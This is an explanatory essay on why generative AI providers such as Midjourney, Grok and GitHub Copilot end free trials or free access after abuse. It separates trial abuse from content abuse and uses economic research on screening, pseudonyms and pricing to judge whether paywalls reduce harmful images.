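# Ending free and anonymous access to generative AI after abuse

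## Free, anonymous and paid access to AI generators

Generative AI services produce text, pictures, video or sound in response to a written request, called a prompt. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are the best-known chatbots. Midjourney is an image generator, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a chatbot that also makes pictures. The provider runs the model on computers it controls, so it decides who can use the service and on what terms. Most providers offer at least part of the service for free. Some people use this free access to do harm, for example by making fake nude pictures of a classmate, and a provider can respond by limiting the service to paying subscribers.

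Midjourney stopped offering free trials in March 2023, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Is Midjourney Free?* (2026). *All Midjourney Plans & Pricing*, from the price-comparison site CostBench, gives the reason only as "abuse", which can refer to two quite different problems.

In January 2026, after an outcry over undressed images of women and children, the social network X began refusing image requests from non-paying users to its Grok account, a public chatbot that replies to posts mentioning it (*XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). The separate Grok app still made images for free at that point, and lawmakers and victims called the new limit "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, Fortune, 2026).

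Both decisions raise the question of whether payment reduces the harm and makes users answerable for what they generate, or whether the company earns money from the harm while the harm moves elsewhere. Each could be partly true, since a price might drive away most casual abusers and still bring in money from those who stay.

### Ways of getting in

A free tier lets people keep using a service at no charge, usually with limits on quantity or features. As of early December 2026, free ChatGPT users can send unlimited everyday text messages, "subject to safeguards against abuse", but have separate limits on making images, uploading files and analysing data, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. They get only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, and must pay to use the larger two, Terra and Sol, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026).

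Google restricted Gemini's free tier in October 2026. Free users can no longer choose a model, and Google's software now sends most everyday prompts to a light model, Flash-Lite, and only harder ones to a stronger model, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini's free tier now forces users into automatic model selection*. Grok also has a free tier, with capped chat, voice and search.

A free trial is a fixed amount of free use that a provider gives once to a new account. According to its *Free Trials* page, Midjourney still offers a limited trial in niji · journey, its companion phone app, but none on its main website or on Discord, the chat platform where many people use the service.

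A free tier usually renews itself, but a trial runs out, and anyone who wants more must then pay or open another account. Trial abuse is taking more free use than the provider offers one person, for example through throwaway accounts, whatever the person generates. Content abuse is using a generator to make harmful or illegal material. A hobbyist who makes five hundred landscapes on twenty accounts commits trial abuse but not content abuse. The reverse is true of a paying subscriber who makes one fake nude of a colleague. The two overlap, most obviously when someone whom the provider has banned for content comes back on a throwaway account.

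Anonymous access means use without an account, or with an account that the provider cannot tie to a real person. Gemini seems to allow use without an account, since Google states on a help page that people must sign in to switch between models, which implies that they can use the default model without signing in. Far more people probably use an account that the provider cannot tie to them, since one opened with a made-up name and a disposable email address gives the provider very little information. Free access is different from anonymous access, though people often confuse them. Someone who uses Gemini's free tier through a Google account they have had for ten years is hardly anonymous to Google.

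A paywall limits a service, or some of its features, to paying subscribers. Midjourney's paywall covers nearly the whole service, which costs $10 to $120 a month according to CostBench's July 2026 figures. Grok's covers only certain features. Grok's developer, xAI, is now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) lists a free plan with limited daily use and paid plans from $8 to $200 a month. Engadget's *SpaceXAI's Grok* (2026) advises free users to regard the image and video features as premium tools, with a few small exceptions.

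### What a free request costs, and why companies pay for it

Each request occupies expensive chips for a moment, and the provider pays for the chips and electricity whether or not the user pays. This expense, called inference cost, largely explains usage limits, as Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* points out. Text from a small model has become cheap enough that OpenAI lifted its cap on free text chats in August 2026, though it kept the caps on images and voice. In May 2026, Google moved to limits based on how much computing a request takes, and it warns users that they will reach the limit sooner with images, video and music.

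Providers do not usually publish what a picture costs them, but resale prices give a rough idea. Runware, a company that sells developers access to other firms' models, charges about 2.2 cents for one Grok picture, according to its page *Grok Imagine Image*. xAI's own cost could be lower than this selling price, or higher if it sells at a loss. At Runware's rate, a person who makes twenty free pictures a day uses 44 cents' worth a day, or about $13 a month, which is more than the $8 that the cheapest paid Grok plan brings in. A million such people would use $440,000 worth a day.

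By the same arithmetic, the two sorts of abuse cost a company very different amounts. Someone who opens fifty throwaway accounts and takes twenty-five free pictures from each costs the provider about $27, and a few thousand people doing this would be a serious expense. A fake nude of a real person costs the provider two cents. Nearly all of the harm from it falls on the person in the picture, and it costs the company money only later, if at all, through lawsuits, regulators or bad press.

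Companies offer free use despite the expense because they want to grow. People rarely subscribe to something they have never tried, and a company that wants to be the default choice will spend a good deal to get people into the habit of using its product. Google gives college students its Pro plan free for a year, presumably hoping that many will pay to keep it.

Free users also supply data. OpenAI enrols free accounts in model training by default, according to Engadget, and users must find the setting to opt out. Other companies do this too. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the terms in force in November 2025 for six generative AI services, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and list training on users' data by default among the known problems they confirmed.

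Advertising turns free users into a source of income. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users*, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 to signed-in adults on the free tier and its cheapest paid plan, citing high infrastructure costs. At launch, free users could turn off the ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. Advertising also gives a company a reason to prefer signed-in users to anonymous ones if it chooses ads based on a person's earlier chats, as OpenAI partly does.

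OpenAI also gives a public reason. When it lifted the text cap, it said "Access shapes opportunity" and spoke of people getting help when they need it. This is marketing, but it has some substance, because people without a bank card can use only the free tier.

A company that ends free access saves computing power and gains some subscribers, but it loses new users, training data and, if it shows ads, an audience for them. The balance differs between companies, so the fact that a paywall brings in money does not by itself show why a company introduced it.

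### Why a few abusers affect everyone

Millions of users send their prompts to the same AI model, or the same few, although each experiences the chatbot as a private conversation. If the provider adds an output safeguard (a technical block on what the model will produce for any user), it changes the service for all of them. For example, a block on pictures of real people in swimwear stops harassers, but also a shop that wants to show its own fashion model in this year's bikini.

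Users also share computing capacity. Google tells Gemini users that it may change limits without notice when capacity is short, and that it may first limit people without one of its higher paid plans. Paying gives users priority but doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI sells its cheap Go plan subject to "abuse guardrails, and temporary restrictions during high demand", according to *What is ChatGPT Go?*. Heavy use can also lead a company to restrict a feature to paying users, even without abuse. In March 2026 xAI limited Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, to subscribers "in the near term" and cited growth in users, according to LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026). The report relies on social media posts, one of them by an xAI employee, so the stated reason deserves some caution.

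All users of an AI generator share one company, with one name and one set of regulators. When newspapers report that people are using Grok to digitally undress strangers, the reports hurt Grok as a whole, including harmless uses such as making birthday cards.

Pandit and colleagues found that, under the terms they studied, users are solely responsible for making sure that outputs meet the provider's rules and risk losing their accounts if they fail. In principle, this lets the provider act against the offender alone. But losing an account is a penalty only if its owner valued it, and an empty free account takes a few minutes to replace. If banned users can easily return, the provider has to restrict a broader group, such as everyone who uses a certain feature, is in a certain country, or does not pay. A paywall sorts people by whether they pay, which may be only loosely related to how they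 behave.

### What a paywall can change

Requiring payment most directly reduces the number of users, because some people cannot or will not pay. Whether this reduces abuse depends less on how many people leave than on who they are. A service that lost nine-tenths of its users but kept all of its abusers would spend less on computing without reducing abuse.

A paywall can also give the provider more information about the users who remain. New Gemini subscribers must supply a form of payment, and a payment card can usually be traced to a name and to a bank that has identified its customer. This is more than a disposable email address reveals, but well short of an identity check, in which users prove who they are, for instance with an official document and a live selfie. Payment details make users accountable only if someone later uses them.

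Ending free access also changes the company's finances, because it brings in subscriptions and removes the cost of serving free users. A subscriber pays the same amount whatever they generate. An abuser who only cost the company money on the free tier brings in revenue after subscribing, so the company would lose money by banning them. The amount is small for any one person, but it gives the company a financial incentive not to ban abusers.

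Generators also differ in who can see the pictures they make. Midjourney shows users' pictures to others by default, according to its *Plan Information* pages, but has a Stealth mode for people who want to control who sees theirs. On X, the Grok account posted its pictures as public replies. When X limited those requests to subscribers, non-payers could still make pictures in the Grok app, on its website or in the private chatbot, and the service did not automatically share those results publicly, according to a PCMag report that APH Networks reposted as *X Turns Off Grok's Public AI Image Maker For Most Users*. Such a rule can reduce the number of public pictures without reducing the number people make. This may be a real gain for the person in the picture, since public humiliation is part of the injury. But it can mislead anyone trying to measure the abuse, because researchers can count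 only the public pictures.

A paywall alone does not change what a model will produce. A prompt that produced a fake nude for a free user will produce the same one for a subscriber unless the provider has also added or tightened an output safeguard. Paying also buys more capability. ChatGPT subscribers can use stronger models than free users can, and the top Grok plan includes fifty times as much use as the cheapest paid one. Someone who means harm and is willing to pay can therefore end up with a better tool than they had before.

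## Telling trial abuse from content abuse: Midjourney in 2023

Before a provider starts charging for access to stop abuse, it has to find out what people are abusing. Several news reports in late March 2023 linked the end of Midjourney's free trials to deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, video or sound of real people. The company's founder replied that the trouble came from people opening throwaway accounts. If he was right, the case is weak evidence that a paywall prevents harmful pictures.

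### The fakes and the closure

In 2023, Midjourney had 11 full-time employees, according to *What is Midjourney?* (Hetzner, 2023), and more than 13 million members, according to the Washington Post article *How a tiny company with few rules is making fake images go mainstream* (Stanley-Becker and Harwell, 2023). Anyone with a free Discord account could make 25 pictures before having to subscribe.

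On 15 March 2023 Midjourney released version 5 of its model, which drew people far more convincingly than version 4. David Holz, the founder and chief executive, warned users about the new realism. He said the company had added moderators and would enforce its rules more strictly, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney v5 Creates Photorealistic Images and Even Does Hands Correctly* (2023).

Five days after the release, Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative website Bellingcat, posted fake pictures of police arresting Donald Trump. Many people expected a New York grand jury to indict Trump at the time. Higgins said openly that he had made the pictures, but millions of people saw them, and some thought they were real photographs. At the end of that week, a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat fooled many more people. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Ends Free Trials After Fake AI Images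 go Viral* reports that Pablo Xavier, who made the picture, had posted it to a Facebook group for AI art and then to Reddit.

Midjourney's first responses were unrelated to price. Higgins said the company banned him from the service without explanation. Midjourney also began refusing prompts that contained the word "arrested", but this filter was easy to evade. The Verge's *AI image generator Midjourney stops free trials* found that asking for "Donald Trump being arrested" produced no picture, while asking for Trump in handcuffs surrounded by police produced the same scene.

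On Tuesday 28 March, Holz announced on Discord that Midjourney was temporarily disabling free trials because of "extraordinary demand and trial abuse". The company soon turned trials back on with new protections. By Wednesday afternoon Holz had written that these did not seem to be sufficient, and the company turned trials off again. New users then had to pay at least $10 a month, the price of the cheapest plan.

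### What Holz meant by "abuse"

Many journalists understood Holz to mean content abuse. Stanley-Becker and Harwell wrote that his words suggested "nonpaying users were mishandling the technology", in an article mostly about fake pictures of public figures. The Inquirer, a Philippine news site, ran the headline *AI generator Midjourney pauses service over deepfake 'abuse'*. This was a reasonable guess at the time, because Holz had not answered the Post's questions, and on the Wednesday he told about 2,000 listeners on Discord that he was struggling to set rules for pictures of real people.

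He then wrote to several publications to correct them. Gizmodo's *Midjourney Shuts Down Free Trial Access Amid Deepfake Bonanza* quotes an email in which he blamed "massive amounts of people making throwaway accounts to get free images". This had coincided with a temporary shortage of GPUs, the chips that run the model, and together they were bringing down the service for paying users. He told The Verge that the cause was "probably a viral how-to video in china". Midjourney had required an active email address to limit each person to one trial, but this protection failed. The Verge corrected its story on 30 March.

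Midjourney's $10 plan came with 3.3 hours of GPU time a month, which Android Authority's *Is Midjourney free?* (2025) estimates is enough for about 200 pictures. Anyone willing to register eight throwaway accounts, at 25 pictures each, could get the same number for free, and then do it again. At roughly a minute of GPU time per picture, ten thousand such accounts would use more than 4,000 hours. During a shortage, that leaves less GPU time for paying subscribers.

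Holz also pointed out that the free trial had never included version 5. Trial users got version 4, which was then five months old, while the viral pictures are thought to have come from version 5. If so, the people who made them had paid for access, and closing the trial could not have stopped them.

All of this comes from Midjourney, which had an obvious reason to prefer a story about too many eager users to one about political fakes. The company published no count of the throwaway accounts, and Holz was only guessing about the video. The Decoder's *Midjourney ends free image creation, but finally comes to the web* says flatly that the closure had nothing to do with the fakes, but offers no evidence beyond what Holz had told the press.

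Part of Holz's account has better support. PetaPixel reported on 17 March, before the matter was in dispute, that only paying customers could use version 5. Holz also wrote "trial abuse" in his original notice, before journalists asked him to explain, and the phrase fits people taking too many trials better than it fits fake pictures of the Pope. The email requirement is also consistent with his explanation, since it would do nothing about deepfakes, although Holz's word is the only evidence that this was the protection the company tried. His explanation is probably mostly true. The bad publicity may have made the decision easier, but no public evidence settles that.

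### A poor precedent for stopping deepfakes

Midjourney's most famous fakes seem to have come from subscribers, so people are wrong to cite it as a company that stopped deepfakes by charging money. Gizmodo suggested that ending free trials might still slow the problem by reducing the number of people who could make fakes. That is possible, since version 4, the trial version, could also depict real people, though less convincingly. But nobody seems to have measured the effect, and anyone could still get the more convincing version for $10.

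Harmful pictures remained a problem after the trials ended. In August 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *AI image tool Midjourney is being used to generate conspiratorial and racist images*, a study with 100 examples. The examples included fabricated pictures of George Floyd committing crimes and of "crisis actors" at a school shooting. Some could date from before the trials ended, so the study cannot show how many came from subscribers.

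Midjourney continued to treat content abuse as a separate problem with separate remedies. It claimed 68 "moderators and guides" by the time of that study, up from about three dozen in March. It changed its community guidelines to prohibit misleading people about the nature and origin of a picture, according to Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney ceases free trials as it unveils subscription plans*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, it blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Trump, as Value the Markets' *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* reports. That block was an output safeguard that also applied to subscribers. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, is a closer precedent for charging in response to content abuse. It limited its cloning tool to paying users in early 2023 after people faked celebrities' voices.

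### Whether the trial came back

Holz called the closure temporary, and Midjourney has lifted it at least twice. It restored the trial for one weekend when it launched version 5.1, according to Android Authority. *Midjourney is now free for everyone* (Tarantola, 2024) reported that the company opened its website to everyone in August 2024 and again gave new users 25 free pictures. They had to sign in with a Discord or Google account. The headline overstated the change, because Midjourney's own post said it was "temporarily turning on free trials".

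The trial was unavailable again by November 2025, and Midjourney now offers only the limited one in its niji · journey app. Apart from those short reopenings, the temporary measure has lasted more than three and a half years.

The 2024 reopening also bears on the dispute over why Midjourney closed its trial. By then Midjourney had replaced version 5 with newer models, so if it had closed the trial for fear of realistic fakes, it would have had more reason to keep it closed. The reopening is easier to explain if the problem had been throwaway accounts and a shortage of chips, because Midjourney could try again once it had chips to spare.

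### How to tell which abuse it is

Outsiders had to rely on Holz's emails, but a provider can check its own records. Evidence of trial abuse is mainly in the account records, while evidence of content abuse is mainly in the pictures and complaints about them.

| Where to look | Trial abuse | Content abuse |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts | A sudden burst, with many accounts sharing a device, a network address or a pattern of email names | Often nothing unusual |
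| Free quota | Users exhaust it, then abandon the account | Users may need only one or two pictures |
| Pictures | Mostly harmless | Filters or moderators flag them, and many show real people |
| Complaints | Subscribers report slow or failing service | Victims, relatives, schools or journalists report particular pictures |
| Midjourney in March 2023 | The throwaway accounts Holz described | The Trump and Pope pictures |

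Each sign can mislead. A university or mobile phone network may put thousands of innocent people behind one network address, and many honest users finish a trial and decide against the service. Many cases of content abuse go unreported, because someone whose classmate has made a fake nude of them may never find out. A low number of reports is therefore weaker evidence that abuse is rare than a low number of throwaway accounts.

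To identify which kind of abuse caused a problem, we can ask which change to the service would have prevented it. Limiting each person to one account would have ended the trial abuse, but Higgins could still have made his pictures. If every picture had been harmless, there would have been no content abuse, but the throwaway accounts would still have overloaded the chips.

The provider should then trace the harmful pictures to the accounts that made them. If subscribers made half of them, ending free access can remove at most the other half, and less if some of the free users responsible start to pay. Midjourney's version numbers allowed a crude version of this check. A provider with proper logs can check much more precisely, and a regulator or journalist judging a paywall could reasonably ask for the result.

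Trial abuse and content abuse overlap when a banned harasser keeps coming back on free accounts, leaving records of both throwaway accounts and flagged pictures. Ending the trial helps because each return now costs at least $10, but this depends on the company finding and banning the harasser each time.

A fee deters trial abuse more than content abuse because the provider charges it per account. At Midjourney's lowest price, someone who used to run fifty free accounts would have to pay $500 a month to keep them. Hardly anyone would, since the only point of having fifty accounts was to avoid paying. Someone who wants to humiliate one person needs only one account for one evening, which costs $10. Whether that deters them depends on how badly they want the picture and what other tools they could use.

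### Later closures, and the reasons companies gave

In April 2026, GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, closed trials of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, for much the same stated reason. In *Pausing new GitHub Copilot Pro trials*, GitHub (2026) reported "a significant rise in abuse of our free trial system". It stopped new trials of the Pro plan on 10 April and paused existing ones three days later, but kept its free tier, Copilot Free. GitHub did not describe the abuse, but it wrote of misuse "of the trial system" and did not mention harmful code, which points to trial abuse.

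About ten days after the first notice, GitHub also stopped accepting new subscribers to its Pro, Pro+ and student plans. This time it blamed the cost of computing. Programmers were running several AI agents at once for long stretches, and it had become common for "a handful of requests" to cost more than the plan's monthly price. In June, GitHub began reopening sign-ups in stages. *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026), its announcement of the change, did not mention the trials.

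Midjourney and GitHub both stopped tolerating trial abuse when they were short of computing power. A company with spare chips may tolerate many throwaway accounts, so one that blames abuse for ending free trials can be telling the truth but leaving out the shortage. The GitHub case also shows that a flat fee may not prevent overuse. It keeps out people who want free access, but the company can still lose money on subscribers who use more than they pay for.

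Google has cut free use without blaming abuse. In late 2025 developers found that it had reduced their free use of Gemini Flash, a mid-range model, from 250 requests a day to 20. The cut applied to the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. In a thread on Google's forum titled *Do they really think we wouldn't notice a 92% free tier quota?*, one developer complained that there had been no warning. A reply on Google's behalf said the company had made the cut "to free up compute" for two newer products in heavy demand. It described the free tier as a place to test a model before moving to the paid service, and as "not likely to persist".

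Several developers in the thread instead suspected that Google had offered generous limits until people had built their software around Gemini, then cut the limits to make them pay. Both explanations could be true, and neither involves misuse by free users, so this cut does not belong among responses to abuse.

The same goes for the October 2026 cut to Gemini's free tier. Engadget's *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9* reports no explanation from Google, but the details suggest its motives were cost and sales. People on the cheapest paid plan, at $5 a month, also lost the advanced Pro model and would have to move to a $20 plan to get it back. Google would have had no reason to take anything away from paying users if it had been trying to stop abuse by free users.

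## Estimating whom a price will turn away

A provider that knows free accounts made most of the harmful pictures still has to estimate how many of the people who made them would leave if it charged. Economists call it screening when a provider sets a price or other hurdle so that wanted users pass and unwanted users give up.

### How a price sorts users

The value a user puts on access to a service is the most they would pay rather than go without it. If the price is $10 a month, a user who would pay up to $15 stays and one who would pay only $4 leaves. The provider doesn't know these values in advance, but it finds out who stays once it starts charging.

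A price of $10 separates abusers from everyone else cleanly only if nearly all legitimate users value access at more than $10 and nearly all abusers value it at less. There is little reason to expect this. Legitimate users range from people who make one birthday card a year and would pay nothing to designers who would pay $50. Abusers vary too, from a teenager who types a cruel prompt because it is free to someone who sells fake nudes for a living. Since the two ranges overlap, any price will drive away some legitimate users and keep some abusers, and a higher price will drive away more of both.

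What people will pay also depends on their income and on what else they can use. A student without a bank card may benefit greatly from a free chatbot and still have to leave when it starts charging. An abuser who knows of a free tool that does the same job will not pay $10, however badly they want the picture, so they may leave and continue the abuse with the other tool.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A generator has 1,000,000 free users, and 2% of them (20,000) are abusers who each make 20 abusive images a day, or 400,000 a day in total. When the provider ends free access, 10% of the abusers and 3% of the other users pay to stay.

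The number of abusers falls from 20,000 to 2,000, and the number of other users falls from 980,000 to 29,400. If each remaining abuser still makes 20 images a day, their daily total drops by 90%, from 400,000 to 40,000. But abusers now make up about 6.4% of users (2,000 of 31,400), up from 2%.

If the higher quota of a paid plan lets each remaining abuser make 60 images a day, together they make 120,000, and the total falls by 70% instead of 90%.

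Let *a* be the fraction of abusers who pay, *b* the fraction of other users who pay, and *k* the average number of abusive images per paying abuser divided by the average per abuser before the price was introduced. The fraction of abusive images that remains is *a* × *k*, which is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 in the example. The price multiplies the ratio of abusers to other users by *a*/*b*, so abusers' share of users rises whenever they are more likely to pay than other users.

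The table changes only *a*, the fraction of abusers who pay, and leaves everything else as it was.

| Abusers who pay | Abusers left | Their share of users | Abusive images, at 20 a day each | Abusive images, at 60 a day each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.7% | down 99% | down 97% |
| 3% | 600 | 2% | down 97% | down 91% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 6.4% | down 90% | down 70% |
| 40% | 8,000 | 21.4% | down 60% | up 20% |

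The result depends heavily on the share of abusers who pay, which is also the number outsiders are least likely to know. If 40% of abusers pay and use their bigger quotas, the paywall increases abuse, even though the service has lost more than 96% of its users.

The fraction of other users who pay, *b*, does not affect the number of abusive images, so a company that announces only how many free users left tells us very little about abuse.

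A rising share of abusers does make them easier for the provider to find. If its moderators check 1,000 accounts at random, they should find about 20 abusers before the paywall and about 64 after it. With 31,400 accounts instead of a million, they could even check them all.

### Charging for each use

The idea of deterring abuse by requiring money or work from users is older than generative AI, and researchers have developed it most carefully for junk email. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle for each message. The puzzle might take ten seconds to solve, but the recipient's computer could check the answer in a hundredth of a second. Because the puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient, a sender could not reuse an old answer or save effort by solving many puzzles together.

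If a computer had to spend ten seconds on each message, it could send at most 8,640 a day. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but a junk mailer would need about 116 computers to reach a million addresses in a day. Dwork and Naor wanted to "restrain, but not prohibit" access. They rejected charging money because they did not want a note to a friend to cost as much as a stamp, and they feared that people would then use email too little.

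This scheme screens by volume. A junk message is worth a tiny fraction of a cent to its sender and a personal letter far more, so a small charge per message could in principle fall between the two.

A subscription to an image generator works in almost the opposite way, since the first picture costs $10 and the next hundred or so cost nothing extra. Charging per picture would do more to restrain someone who produces abusive pictures in bulk, but not someone who, like the letter writer, wants a single item, in this case a fake nude, and values it highly.

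The scheme did not work even for email, where the gap in value looked so wide. Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that an ordinary computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to own and run. Spammers had at one time charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per message, and at that price a machine sending 2,000 messages a day would earn $2, a $1 profit. To make spam unprofitable, the puzzle had to keep each machine below 2,000 messages a day, which meant about 43 seconds of work per message.

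A limit of 2,000 messages is about 33 times what someone who sends 60 needs. But spammers would buy fast computers, while ordinary people would use whatever they had, and even the fairest puzzles then available ran four times as fast on the best machines as on the worst. This difference in speed cut the margin between normal use and the limit to a factor of about 8.

Spammers could also avoid paying for the computation by hijacking other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and aimed to reduce spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email. Meeting that target meant limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, which required nearly six minutes of work per message and shrank the margin to about 4.

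Ordinary users differ too much for such thin margins. Laurie and Clayton examined one day of email records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. That day, 93.5% of senders sent fewer than 60 emails, but a few sent many more, and between 0.6% and 1.6% would have exceeded the daily limits. Because many people switch on a computer just before they write, Laurie and Clayton also calculated hourly limits, which would have obstructed between 5% and 13% of legitimate users.

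Clayton later restated the argument in a mailing-list thread titled *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, saying that work light enough for good senders to do is too light to separate them from bad ones. Dwork came to agree that hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable, according to an article on CircleID, a website about the internet industry. The same article describes a repair proposed by two other researchers, Camp and Liu, that combines the puzzles with a record of each sender's past behaviour. Most machines never send mail directly, and when a new one starts, the chance that it is sending spam is over 95%. The repair is more promising than the puzzle alone because it uses evidence of what senders have done.

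Laurie and Clayton could calculate a break-even point for spammers because spammers want a profit. Someone who uses an AI generator to humiliate a classmate has no such point, so nobody can calculate the fee that would stop them. But the two difficulties Laurie and Clayton found also apply to AI generators. Legitimate users vary enormously in how much they use and can afford, and some abusers will use other people's resources, such as a stolen card or a hijacked paid account.

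### The same fee for rich and poor

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can shed a bad reputation by taking a new name, as they can with throwaway accounts. In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs. Both do well if they cooperate, but each can gain at the other's expense by cheating. Members can see how everyone has behaved under their current names.

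Cooperation is easy to maintain when nobody can change names, because the others punish a cheat at the next meeting. But if new names are free, a cheat can return at once posing as a newcomer. The community can protect itself by treating all newcomers badly for a while, so that starting again carries a penalty. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues", and their example is eBay sellers who sent goods to established buyers at once but made new buyers wait for a cheque to clear.

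Dues are unfair to honest newcomers, and they waste some of the benefit of cooperating. In the model, if a fraction α of members are replaced each period, the community achieves 1 − α/(2 − α) of the benefit of full cooperation, or about 95% when a tenth are replaced. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can do noticeably better, as long as names are free and people occasionally make mistakes.

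An entry fee for each new name would deter cheating if everyone felt the fee equally, since an honest member pays it once and a cheat pays it repeatedly. Friedman and Resnick consider what happens when some members are poor and others are so wealthy that they feel a given fee only a hundredth as much. They also suppose that a tenth of members leave each period. An honest member can then expect to gain about 10 units from belonging, so a poor person will not join if the fee is above 10. Cheating once gains an extra unit, and a wealthy member doesn't feel a loss that large until the fee reaches 100. Any fee that deters the wealthy cheats therefore shuts out all the poor. Friedman and Resnick conclude that the best available fee will often exclude some people and still fail to deter the wealthiest.

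Two differences make the case for an AI paywall weaker still. Cheats in the model lose the name they paid for, but people who abuse a generator lose what they paid for only if the provider catches and bans them. A subscription also charges well-behaved users every month, whereas a one-off joining fee would fall mainly on people who keep having to rejoin.

Friedman and Resnick preferred a different remedy, in which a trusted intermediary would give each person one permanent pseudonym per community, using cryptography so that even the intermediary would not know whose it was. People could stay anonymous but could not start over under a new one, and poor people would not have to pay.

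### What changes when something stops being free

In the models so far, $1 is only slightly more than nothing. People react much more strongly than that to the difference between free and cheap. In 2007 Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely published experiments on this. In the best known, they offered customers one chocolate each, either a Lindt truffle for 15 cents or a plainer Hershey's Kiss for 1 cent. They then cut both prices by a cent, which made the Kiss free.

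The price difference was still 14 cents, so a customer who only compared costs and benefits had no reason to switch chocolates. But according to Ariely's *Predictably Irrational* (2008), the share choosing the truffle fell from 73% to 31%, and the share choosing the Kiss rose from 27% to 69%. Economists call this the zero price effect.

This suggests that a very low fee may drive away a large share of the users that a moderate fee would, so cutting the price from $10 to $1 might not bring many of them back. It also suggests that a rival generator that is still free will attract more people than its quality alone would justify. However, a provider cannot use the experiment to estimate how many users to expect, because participants chose between two sweets rather than deciding whether to subscribe.

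A price may also affect how people think about their obligations. In a later field experiment, Zhang, Lane and Grisolia found that social norms drove people's choices when goods were free, while material benefits mattered most when goods had a price. If people behave similarly on a paid service, a fee could weaken their sense that some uses are wrong.

The standard evidence for this worry is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, while the other four served as a comparison. The fine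 was removed at the start of week 17.

The fine was meant to discourage late pick-ups but roughly doubled them. The six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups per centre per week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the comparison centres, the average fell slightly, from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may have feared some unknown penalty, such as losing their child's place, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Either could explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended. The researchers accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

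Later evidence is mixed. Attempts to reproduce the result with online surveys failed. People who imagined themselves in the day-care situation said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and went back to their earlier answers when the fine was removed. What people say in a survey is weaker evidence than what parents did in Haifa, but the Haifa result comes from only six centres with a fine.

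A real fine also worked in France. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studies Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of 40%. The town had first consulted parents and explained the burden on staff. The fine rose with the parents' income and the length of the delay, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort. The town made these changes together, so we cannot tell which mattered, but parents had no reason to think the fine was the worst penalty they could face.

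Everyone pays a subscription, whether or not they misbehave, so it is less likely than either fine to seem like the price of misbehaving. The risk is probably greatest when a company responds to a scandal over a particular feature by selling access to that feature, since some users may conclude that the company now permits what it used to tolerate. The worked example left this out. If 5% of the 29,400 harmless users who paid drew that conclusion and began making abusive images, there would be 1,470 new abusers in addition to the 2,000 who stayed. Nobody has shown that this happens with AI generators, but a provider can guard against it with little effort by continuing to ban abusers and saying so when it introduces the fee.

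### Casual and determined abusers

Much of the disagreement about paywalls comes from people imagining different abusers. A casual abuser sees others using a generator to undress strangers in photos, or thinks of a cruel joke, and tries it because it is free and takes ten seconds. A small obstacle, such as having to find a bank card or wait until tomorrow, may be enough to stop them. A determined abuser has a stronger motive, such as a grudge against a particular person, a political aim or a business, and will pay or look for another way to get the picture. Some already pay nudification services.

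Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, considered both kinds for propaganda. They expected cheap AI text to bring in more propagandists, because a campaign might become worthwhile for people who could not afford one before. A price should turn away the smallest of these. But they also expected firms that sell propaganda to gain from automation, and such a firm can treat $10 a month as an ordinary expense. They list stricter limits on model use among many possible measures and say that no single measure would remove the threat.

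In the example, all abusers were equally active. Suppose instead that the 2,000 who pay were already the most determined before the paywall and made 100 abusive images a day each, while the other 18,000 made about 11 each. The daily total before the paywall is still 400,000. The paywall still removes 90% of abusers but only half of the images, even if the payers don't use their larger quotas.

Casual abusers still matter. A fake nude that a classmate makes on a whim can hurt its victim as much as one made by a professional, and the victim may be someone no determined abuser would have chosen. If each abuser in the example targets different people, driving away 18,000 of them spares many thousands of victims, regardless of how the number of images changes. Counting only images would not reveal this, because a single obsessive user can make hundreds of one person.

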